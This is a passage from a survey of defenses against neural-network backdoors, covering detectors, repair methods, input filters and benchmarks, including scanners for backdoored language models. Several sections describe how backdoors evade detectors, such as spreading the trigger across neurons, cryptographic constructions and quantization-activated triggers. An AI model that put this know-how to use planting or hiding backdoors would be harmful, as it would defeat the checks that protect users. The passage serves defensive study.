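Artificial Brain Stimulation (ABS), introduced by Liu, Lee and colleagues in 2019, looks for the backdoor inside the network. It feeds in clean images, varies the activation of one neuron while holding the rest of its layer fixed, and records how each class's score changes. If a neuron strongly raises one class's score over some range of activation, ABS treats it as a suspect and searches for an input pattern that activates it. If the pattern also causes the model to assign other clean images to that class, ABS flags the model. In the released code, the pattern must succeed on more than 88% of those images.

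ABS assumes that one neuron, or a small group, produces most of the backdoor's effect. Qiu and colleagues found that this assumption often fails even when the attacker doesn't try to evade detection. When they poisoned 11% of the training set, the backdoors worked more than 99% of the time, but the patterns ABS recovered stayed below its detection threshold. In another experiment, they spread the backdoor over many neurons by keeping every weight within 0.01 of its value in a clean network. On CIFAR-10 with one common architecture, the best recovered pattern succeeded on 21.8% of images in the backdoored network and 21.2% in the clean one, which gave ABS almost no basis for distinguishing them.

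To build a meta-classifier, the defender trains many clean and backdoored networks, then trains another classifier to tell them apart, without having to specify in advance what a backdoor looks like. Universal Litmus Patterns (Kolouri, Saha and colleagues, 2020) optimizes a small set of artificial input images together with a classifier that takes the networks' responses to them as input. Meta Neural Trojan Detection (MNTD; Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2021) also optimizes its queries, and it trains on backdoors with randomly varied triggers and target classes to cover many possible attacks. To inspect a suspect model, both methods need only its outputs on the chosen queries.

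Both methods assume the suspect model resembles the training collection, both in how its maker trained it and in the type of backdoor. Qiu and colleagues tested this for MNTD using the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen backdoored model gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen clean one, which is 50% by chance. To save time, MNTD trains its thousands of example networks only briefly, and on CIFAR-10 the clean ones reached an accuracy of 39%. On larger networks with about 80% accuracy, MNTD's AUC was 43.2%. When the clean networks had trained for twice as long as the backdoored ones, the AUC fell to 13.3%, which means MNTD usually rated the clean network as more suspicious. A user with a single model also needs a cutoff score. Using the median score of the training collection as the cutoff classified about half of the test models correctly, no better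 than guessing.

### What the competitions found

*The Trojan Detection Challenge* (Mazeika, Hendrycks and colleagues, 2023) describes a competition at NeurIPS 2022 that tested whether backdoors designed to be inconspicuous are hard to detect. For the main track, the organizers trained 3,000 networks on four image datasets, half of which had backdoors. They made the backdoored networks resemble clean ones and respond only to the exact trigger. Participants developed their detectors on a labeled subset of the networks. In other tracks, participants had to name the target class or locate the trigger in networks known to have a backdoor.

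In the evasive track, participants acted as attackers, each submitting 200 backdoored digit classifiers with attack success rates above 97%. The organizers scored each entry by the highest AUC that any of three detectors achieved on it. The winning entry scored 49.3%, compared with 94.1% for standard backdoors. This scoring was flawed because a defender can detect backdoors from an AUC well below 50% by reversing the detector's verdicts. Even after allowing for this, the winning entries scored better than the organizers' own evasive backdoors. For a final round, the organizers used one of the top three methods to train new networks for the detection teams to examine.

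| Task (measure, in percent) | Best entry | Neural Cleanse | ABS | MNTD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detect backdoors (AUC) | 99.98 | 73.7 | 62.9 | 63.4 |
| Name the target class (accuracy) | 98.6 | 55.7 | 41.6 | 28.6 |
| Locate the trigger (overlap with true area) | 28.4 | 6.6 | – | 5.5 |
| Detect evasive backdoors, final round (AUC) | 100 | 60.3 | 49.0 | 49.8 |

New detectors caught the backdoors that had defeated all three published detectors, and two teams reached 100% in the final round. Finding the trigger remained much harder than detecting that a network had a backdoor.

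Some of the best detectors ran no images through the networks. For three of the four datasets, the team that won the main track trained a basic classifier on simple statistics of each layer's weights. This worked in a favorable setting, where the networks were small and the team had hundreds of labeled networks from the same source as the test set, which someone who downloads a single model from a stranger does not have.

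TrojAI's results fit this explanation. In its detection rounds, teams developed detectors on published reference models, and evaluators tested them on secret models. The rounds started with image classifiers and expanded to text models, reinforcement learning and eventually large language models. Reese and colleagues report that weight analysis was fast and worked best on smaller models with reference sets, but that the traces of a backdoor became statistically insignificant in large architectures. Trigger inversion needed much more computation but was arguably the most successful approach, especially as the models grew. Both methods required substantial new work for each new type of model.

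### Reconstructing triggers in language models

Neural Cleanse relies on gradient descent over pixel values and on a short list of classes. A language model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows more than $10^{22}$ possible five-token triggers. The model can also produce any text, so there is no list of target classes to check.

In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) present a Microsoft scanner that narrows the search for triggers by making the model reproduce its poisoned training data. They found that backdoored models tend to memorize these examples especially well. The scanner gives the model only the marker that normally comes before a user's message, lets it continue under 510 sampling settings, and collects the strings that recur. It then places fragments of these strings in front of ordinary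 prompts and scores them on three effects that triggers tend to have. The trigger's tokens receive little attention from the rest of the prompt (attention is the mechanism by which one token influences how the model processes another), the output becomes less varied, and it differs from what the model would otherwise have written. Finally, the scanner tests whether any of the ten best candidates changes the model's behavior enough to count as a backdoor.

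The reconstructed trigger does not have to be exact. In the smallest model tested, a single token from a five-token trigger activated the backdoor about half the time. The scanner detected 36 of 41 models that had learned to repeat a fixed hostile sentence, and five of six that wrote insecure code when triggered. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but with a sample that small, the false positive rate could still be as high as about 21% (the upper 95% confidence bound). At that rate, most alarms would be false if backdoors are rare.

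The search requires no knowledge of the target behavior, though Bullwinkel and colleagues say this of the whole method. The final test used one measure for repeated text and another for insecure code, so a defender scanning for other behaviors would need a suitable measure for them. The scanner also needs access to the model's weights and mainly addresses triggers that are fixed strings. Microsoft says it works best when the trigger produces a fixed response and recommends using it as part of a broader defense.

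The scanner also depends on the model revealing its poisoned data. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested this on a model whose trigger was an obsessive interest in Harry Potter, expressed in any words. Only one of 512 freely generated texts related to the backdoor, and that text would not have activated it. The experiment used a single sampling setting, so it tested the scanner's premise and not the full scanner, but it suggests that a scanner has less to find when the trigger is defined by meaning. Qin, Hua and colleagues searched for such triggers, already knowing what the backdoor does. They recovered the triggers in toy models but failed in more realistic ones. In the benchmark *Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored*, some techniques could flag poisoned language models, but none reliably revealed the backdoor itself.

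### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Every detector so far has failed on some backdoors, which leaves open whether a better one could catch them all. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir, 2022) addresses this question. It defines a backdoor as undetectable if no efficient (polynomial-time) algorithm can distinguish the backdoored model from an honestly trained one noticeably better than by guessing.

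Their first theorem applies to any classifier, but only when the defender can query the model without seeing its weights. It assumes that secure digital signatures exist, a standard assumption in cryptography. The backdoor responds only to inputs that carry a valid signature, which only the attacker can produce. An efficient defender cannot find even one input on which the backdoored model and the original disagree, because that would amount to forging a signature. Seeing some triggered inputs does not help the defender make new ones.

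The second theorem covers defenders who have the weights and the training data, but it applies to a much narrower class of models. These models use random Fourier features, a technique that draws the hidden layer's weights at random and trains only the output layer. The attacker draws the hidden weights from a tampered distribution. Telling it apart from the proper one would require solving the continuous learning with errors problem, which researchers believe is hard because an efficient solution would yield efficient quantum algorithms for well-studied lattice problems. Goldwasser and colleagues give a similar construction for networks with one hidden layer of random ReLU neurons (units that output zero for negative inputs), based on the assumption that detecting a sparse hidden direction in random data is hard.

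These theorems show that an attacker can build such backdoors, but not that every backdoor is undetectable. The signature construction gives no guarantee against someone who reads the weights, because the machinery for checking signatures might be visible there. The second result does not extend to deep networks in which every layer is trained, like most of the image classifiers in the experiments above. It also does not cover an attacker who can only add poisoned examples, because the construction requires the attacker to choose the random weights. Backdoors learned from poisoned data often leave traces, and the final round of the Trojan Detection Challenge showed that these can remain even after an attacker has optimized against known detectors. But if the cryptographic assumptions hold, no efficient scanner can catch every backdoor in every kind of model, even with full access to the weights.

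## Repairing a suspect model or filtering its inputs

A defender who has to run a model that no test can clear can still try to repair it or screen its inputs.

### Fine-pruning

Gu and colleagues had found neurons that became active only when the trigger was present. Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018), in *Fine-Pruning*, turned this observation into a repair. The defender does not know the trigger, but can look for neurons that stay inactive on clean inputs:

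1. Run clean inputs through the network and record the average activation of each neuron in the last convolutional layer.
2. Remove neurons in order, starting with the least active, and measure clean accuracy after each removal. Stop when accuracy has fallen by a set limit, such as four percentage points.
3. Fine-tune what remains, which means training it a little further on clean data.

Removing the first neurons usually changes nothing, because they respond to neither clean nor triggered inputs. Pruning then removes the neurons the backdoor uses, and the attack success rate drops sharply while clean accuracy holds. Liu and colleagues tested this on a face-recognition network triggered by a pair of sunglasses, a spoken-digit recognizer triggered by a noise pattern, and a traffic-sign network that misread triggered signs at random. The backdoors stopped working once pruning had removed 68%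 to 82% of the layer's neurons.

Pruning alone assumes that the backdoor has its own neurons. An attacker can break this assumption by making the backdoor share neurons with the ordinary task. In a face network built this way, the backdoor survived until pruning had pushed clean accuracy below 23%. Fine-tuning alone has the opposite weakness. If the backdoor does have its own neurons, clean images don't activate them, so training on clean images barely changes their weights. Using both steps should cover both cases. The attack success rates, in percent, were:

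| Network | Backdoor's neurons | No defense | Fine-tuning | Fine-pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | separate | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Faces | shared | 99.8 | 0 | 0 |
| Spoken digits | separate | 77.0 | 43.5 | 2.0 |
| Spoken digits | shared | 78.0 | 52.0 | 0 |
| Traffic signs | separate | 99.1 | 92.1 | 28.8 |
| Traffic signs | shared | 89.9 | 41.9 | 36.6 |

Fine-pruning lowered clean accuracy by at most 0.2 points. The traffic-sign figures are high partly because that backdoor has no target class, so any wrong sign counts as a success for the attack. Whether a backdoor uses separate or shared neurons doesn't explain every result in the table. Fine-tuning removed the face backdoor even though its neurons were separate, and it lowered the spoken-digit attack's success rate only from 78% to 52% even though that backdoor's neurons were shared.

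### Later repair methods

Low activity on clean inputs is only a rough sign that a neuron contributes to a backdoor. Later methods optimize the repair directly, still using only clean data.

Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Bridging Mode Connectivity in Loss Landscapes and Adversarial Robustness*, repair a model by moving its weights along a curve toward those of another model. The second model can be a fine-tuned copy of the first, or another suspect model. If $w_1$ and $w_2$ are the two sets of weights, the curve is

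$$\phi_\theta(t) = (1-t)^2 w_1 + 2t(1-t)\,\theta + t^2 w_2 ,$$

and the defender adjusts $\theta$ so that the models along it have a low average error on clean data. A model slightly away from one end, for instance at $t=0.1$, is often free of the backdoor even when both ends have it. On CIFAR-10, 2,500 clean images gave a model with 88% clean accuracy and an attack success rate of 1.1%. With 50 images, the attack success rate was still only 2.5%, but clean accuracy was 63%.

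Neural Attention Distillation fine-tunes a copy of the suspect model and uses it as a fixed teacher. It then trains the suspect model to label clean images correctly while matching the teacher's attention maps, which record how strongly each part of an image activates a layer. With 5% of the clean training data, Li, Lyu and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Attention Distillation*, lowered the average attack success rate over six attacks from 99.0% to 7.2%, while fine-tuning alone lowered it to 37.4%. But they chose the weight on matching attention maps separately for each attack, and a defender does not know which attack they face.

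In *Adversarial Neuron Pruning Purifies Backdoored Deep Models*, Wu and Wang (2021) noticed that small, deliberately harmful changes to a backdoored network's neurons tend to make it predict the target class even without the trigger. Their method gives each neuron a value between 0 and 1, optimizes these values so that the network stays accurate with and without the worst such changes, and then removes the neurons with the lowest values. The network they tested has 11 million weights but only 4,810 neurons, so there were few values to optimize and 500 clean images were enough. The average success rate of six attacks fell from 97.6% to 1.2%, and clean accuracy fell by 1.5 points. The attacks included input-aware triggers, which Neural Cleanse misses.

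I-BAU, short for Implicit Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning, combines the search for a trigger with the repair. Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Unlearning of Backdoors via Implicit Hypergradient*, write the task as

$$\min_\theta \max_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le C} \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L\big(f_\theta(x_i+\delta),\,y_i\big).$$

The inner search looks for one change $\delta$, of limited size and the same for every image, that causes the most error. The outer step adjusts the weights $\theta$ to remove that error, taking into account how the worst $\delta$ shifts as the weights change. Because the search doesn't look for a particular target class, the method also works when every class is a target. Against a backdoor that shifted each triggered image's prediction to the next class, the method lowered the attack success rate from 85.0% to 10.5%, while Neural Cleanse left it at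 82.9%. With only 100 clean images, the method reduced another attack's success rate from nearly 100% to 4.0%, but clean accuracy fell from 84.9% to 76.9%.

All these papers use earlier repairs as baselines, and their results for the same baseline differ widely. Three of them applied fine-pruning to CIFAR-10 networks with a simple patch as the trigger. The attack success rate after the repair was 5.3% in Wu and Wang's experiment, 96.7% in Zeng and colleagues' and 99.7% in Li and colleagues'. The amount of clean data can't explain this, since the experiment with the best result used the least. Li and colleagues suspect that clean and backdoor behavior were mixed in their network's last convolutional layer because it had too few neurons. When Zeng and colleagues used Neural Attention Distillation as a baseline on traffic signs, clean accuracy fell from about 97% to between 10% and 48%. They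 blame its default preprocessing, which flips images at random and so changes what some signs mean.

### Whether the backdoor is really gone

*Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense* (2024) reports that repaired models can keep some of the backdoor's features even when the attack success rate is very low. Fine-tuning these models on a few poisoned examples quickly restored the backdoor, and an attacker who could only query the model could also reactivate it. This is a practical risk for anyone who repairs a downloaded model and then adapts it with data they have not checked.

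Some backdoors survive repair. *Backdoor in the Loop* (2026) studies a retriever, the component that finds documents for an AI search agent. On one test, the trigger lowered the agent's F1 score, a measure of answer quality, from 54.0% to 25.6%. Fine-tuning on 27,500 clean examples left a large gap between clean and triggered performance, whether or not the researchers pruned 30% of the weights first. They also planted their own backdoor and trained the model to unlearn it, hoping this would remove the attacker's too. Their own backdoor's success rate fell from 100% to 0%, but the attacker's persisted.

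*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* concludes that both detection and mitigation need further research.

In some special cases, a defender can have a guarantee. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, show how to neutralize even undetectable backdoors without finding them, if the correct labels have a suitable mathematical structure. A simplified example gives the idea. Suppose that the correct answer is a linear function $f$, in arithmetic modulo some number, and that the model is right on 99% of all inputs. Instead of running the model on $x$, the defender draws a random $r$, runs the model on $x+r$ and on $r$, and uses

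$$f(x) = f(x+r) - f(r).$$

Each of the two inputs is completely random on its own, so a trigger in $x$ never reaches the model. The model has a 1% probability of being wrong on each input, so the difference is correct at least 98% of the time, whatever $x$ contains. Repeating this with new values of $r$ and taking the most common answer makes errors even rarer.

The method doesn't need access to the weights, and its guarantee depends on the true labels, which the attacker doesn't control. The results cover labels that are close to linear or polynomial functions, among others. Photographs have no known structure of this kind, so nobody can work out that a picture shows a stop sign, for example, by combining the labels of two random images.

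### Screening inputs with STRIP

A trigger that works on every image should also work on a blend of two images. *STRIP* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2019) therefore blends each incoming image with many randomly chosen clean ones, usually 100, and runs the model on every blend. Blending a clean picture of a dog with other pictures should lower the model's confidence in its predictions. If the picture contains a trigger, the model should keep predicting the target class with high confidence.

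The filter measures this with entropy. If $y_{n,i}$ is the probability that the model gives to class $i$ for blend $n$, with $N$ blends and $M$ classes, then

$$H = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\sum_{i=1}^{M} y_{n,i}\log_2 y_{n,i}.$$

For ten classes, $H$ runs from 0, when the model is certain about every blend, to $\log_2 10 \approx 3.32$ bits, when it gives every class equal probability on every blend. The filter flags inputs with a low $H$. Because $H$ measures confidence and not agreement between blends, a model that confidently gave each blend a different label would also score 0. The method works to the extent that blending makes the model less confident about clean images.

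The defender can set the threshold using clean images alone. In one CIFAR-10 test, clean inputs had a mean entropy of 0.97 bits and a standard deviation of 0.30. If the values are normally distributed, 1% of them fall below $0.97 - 2.33\times 0.30 \approx 0.27$, and Gao and colleagues used 0.28. With thresholds set to reject 1% of clean inputs, the filter missed no triggered images in four of five tests. It missed 1.85% in the other test, on handwritten digits, where the mean entropy of clean inputs was only 0.20 bits, which left little room for a lower threshold.

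STRIP also detected a trigger that covered the whole image, and ten triggers that each had a different target class. Both cases are hard for Neural Cleanse. On traffic signs, blending each input with ten other images was enough, and the check added about 6 milliseconds to a prediction that took 4.6 milliseconds.

STRIP fails when blending inputs disables the trigger. Source-specific triggers, which work only on images from certain classes, can evade it because blending weakens the features they depend on. Gao and colleagues say that STRIP is not effective against these triggers, and *Quantization Backdoors to Deep Learning Commercial Frameworks* (2021) confirmed experimentally that they evade STRIP, Neural Cleanse and ABS. Input-aware triggers and WaNet's warping cause similar problems.

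An adaptive attacker can also train the model so that triggered blends no longer have low entropy. Gao and colleagues tried this themselves, and the attack still succeeded 99.95% of the time. But this training raised the entropy of clean inputs above 3.0 bits, close to the maximum, which a defender could notice. *Live Trojan Attacks on Deep Neural Networks* (2020) avoided this warning sign by matching the entropies of clean and triggered inputs, so that no threshold could separate them.

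### Other input filters

SentiNet, which Chou, Tramèr and colleagues introduced in 2018, finds the image region that most influenced the prediction and pastes it onto clean images. If the region makes the model confidently mislabel them, SentiNet flags the input. Gao and colleagues cite SentiNet error rates of 5.74% for missed triggers and 6.04% for false alarms. Februus (Doan, Abbasnejad and Ranasinghe, 2020) removes the most influential region and fills it in with a generative network, so the user still gets a prediction for a triggered image. Both methods need the trigger to occupy a limited area, because a trigger that covers or warps the whole image leaves no separate region to test or repaint.

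ONION, by Qi, Chen and colleagues (2021), applies a similar idea to text. It deletes words whose removal makes a sentence much more probable according to a language model. This catches a nonsense word inserted into a film review, but it helps little when the trigger is an ordinary phrase or a style of writing, because no single word stands out.

### Comparing defenses under the same conditions

The benchmarks TrojanZoo (Pang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) and BackdoorBench (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2022) run many attacks and defenses in common code so that results can be compared. TrojanZoo's evaluations showed trade-offs for both attacks and defenses, such as between an attack's effectiveness and its ability to evade detection. The largest recent comparison is *SoK: The Last Line of Defense* by Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025), who note that BackdoorBench evaluated only 12 defenses under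 limited threat models.

Abad and colleagues reviewed 183 papers on defenses. About 73% of the defenses had been through tests on handwritten digits or CIFAR-10, and only about 20% on ImageNet, a set of more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes. Some 58% of the papers considered an adaptive attacker. The team then ran over 3,000 experiments of their own, with four network architectures, five attacks and poisoning rates from 0.5% to 20% of the whole training set. These are some of their averages at a poisoning rate of 1%, in percent:

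| Defense | CIFAR-100: attack success | CIFAR-100: clean accuracy | ImageNet: attack success | ImageNet: clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Attention Distillation | 33.2 | 64.5 | 50.0 | 0.1 |
| I-BAU | 24.6 | 40.2 | 0.9 | 2.1 |
| Spectral signatures | 63.5 | 57.9 | 84.6 | 16.0 |
| MetaSift | 22.7 | 12.3 | 0.2 | 70.8 |

Without any attack or defense, the four architectures averaged about 80% clean accuracy on CIFAR-100 and 69% on ImageNet. I-BAU therefore had a low attack success rate on ImageNet only because it had ruined the model. On CIFAR-100, it reduced accuracy to about 40% even when there was no backdoor, so a user who applied it as a precaution could lose half the model's accuracy without any benefit. MetaSift, which picks out a clean subset of the training data, was the only defense that worked well on ImageNet, but on CIFAR-100 it lowered accuracy to 12%.

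A defense that keeps accuracy high but leaves the backdoor in place is more dangerous than one that ruins accuracy. Anyone with a few hundred clean images would notice an accuracy of 0.1% and discard the repaired model, but the same test would not reveal the backdoor.

Abad and colleagues used each defense's default settings throughout. They consider this the only fair and realistic choice, but acknowledge that it probably made several defenses look worse than they could be. A defender can't tune a method against an unknown trigger, but could notice a collapse in clean accuracy and adjust the settings, so the ImageNet results may be too pessimistic about methods that failed this way.

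### An unfair test for spectral signatures

The poisoning rates in this comparison put spectral signatures at a particular disadvantage, because the proof behind the method requires poisoned examples to be a minority of their class. CIFAR-100 has 50,000 training images, or 500 per class. If an attacker poisons 1% of the whole set, or 500 images, and gives them all the same target label, about half of the images in that class are poisoned.

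When a class contains equal numbers of clean and poisoned images, the two groups lie equally far from the class average, so the method's scores cannot separate them. At a poisoning rate of 5%, about 83% of the target class is poisoned, which pulls the average close to the poisoned images, and the filter tends to remove the clean ones first. On ImageNet, which has roughly 1,280 images per class, even the lowest rate of 0.5% leaves about 83% of the target class poisoned.

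Only the 0.5% rate on CIFAR-100 meets the requirement, with a third of the target class poisoned. Spectral signatures still left an average attack success rate of 41.4% at that rate, so the unsuitable rates explain only part of the poor result. The calculation applies to attacks that relabel images. A clean-label attacker can alter only the 500 images already in the target class, so Abad and colleagues tested their clean-label attack at fewer rates.

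### Defenses on compressed models

Users often compress a model before deploying it, for example by quantization, which stores the weights as 8-bit or 4-bit integers instead of 32-bit numbers. In *Quantization Blindspots*, Pandey and Ye (2025) tested five defenses on models with a simple patch trigger, before and after quantization. They report that 8-bit quantization reduced the detection rate of all five to zero, while the backdoors still worked more than 99% of the time.

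The drop comes entirely from Neural Cleanse. It detected the backdoor in both full-precision models, one trained on CIFAR-10 and one on traffic signs, but in neither 8-bit version. The other four defenses detected nothing even at full precision. Pandey and Ye suggest that the standard settings didn't suit their models, but their protocol is a more basic problem. They gave each defense the model and a set of clean images, whereas activation clustering and spectral signatures look for poisoned training examples and STRIP looks for triggered inputs. The fifth test flagged models with many dormant neurons, although fine-pruning is meant to repair models rather than flag them.

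Neural Cleanse failed on the quantized model because no class had an unusually small mask. In the full-precision CIFAR-10 model, the target class had a mask size of 215.6 against a median of 282.1, an anomaly index of about 2.9. After 8-bit quantization, all ten classes had a mask size of 27.9. Pandey and Ye think that rounding the weights creates flat regions where gradient descent gets no useful direction, but they did not test this. The identical values also fit a simpler explanation, that the software passed no gradient from the quantized model back to the mask. Only the penalty on mask size would then have had any effect, and it would have shrunk every mask equally. In that case, the failure would be due to how they ran the search, and a method that estimates gradients from the model's outputs might still work.

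When both models used simulated 4-bit weights, Neural Cleanse still detected the backdoor in the traffic-sign model but missed the one in the CIFAR-10 model, whose clean accuracy had fallen from 90.8% to 52.7%.

Pandey and Ye recommend running detectors before quantization. This makes sense for the backdoors they tested, but a detector run on the full-precision model can miss a backdoor that stays dormant until the user quantizes the model. *Quantization Backdoors to Deep Learning Commercial Frameworks* demonstrates such attacks. It notes that Neural Cleanse may catch the simple ones in the quantized model, but that source-specific versions evaded all four detectors tested.
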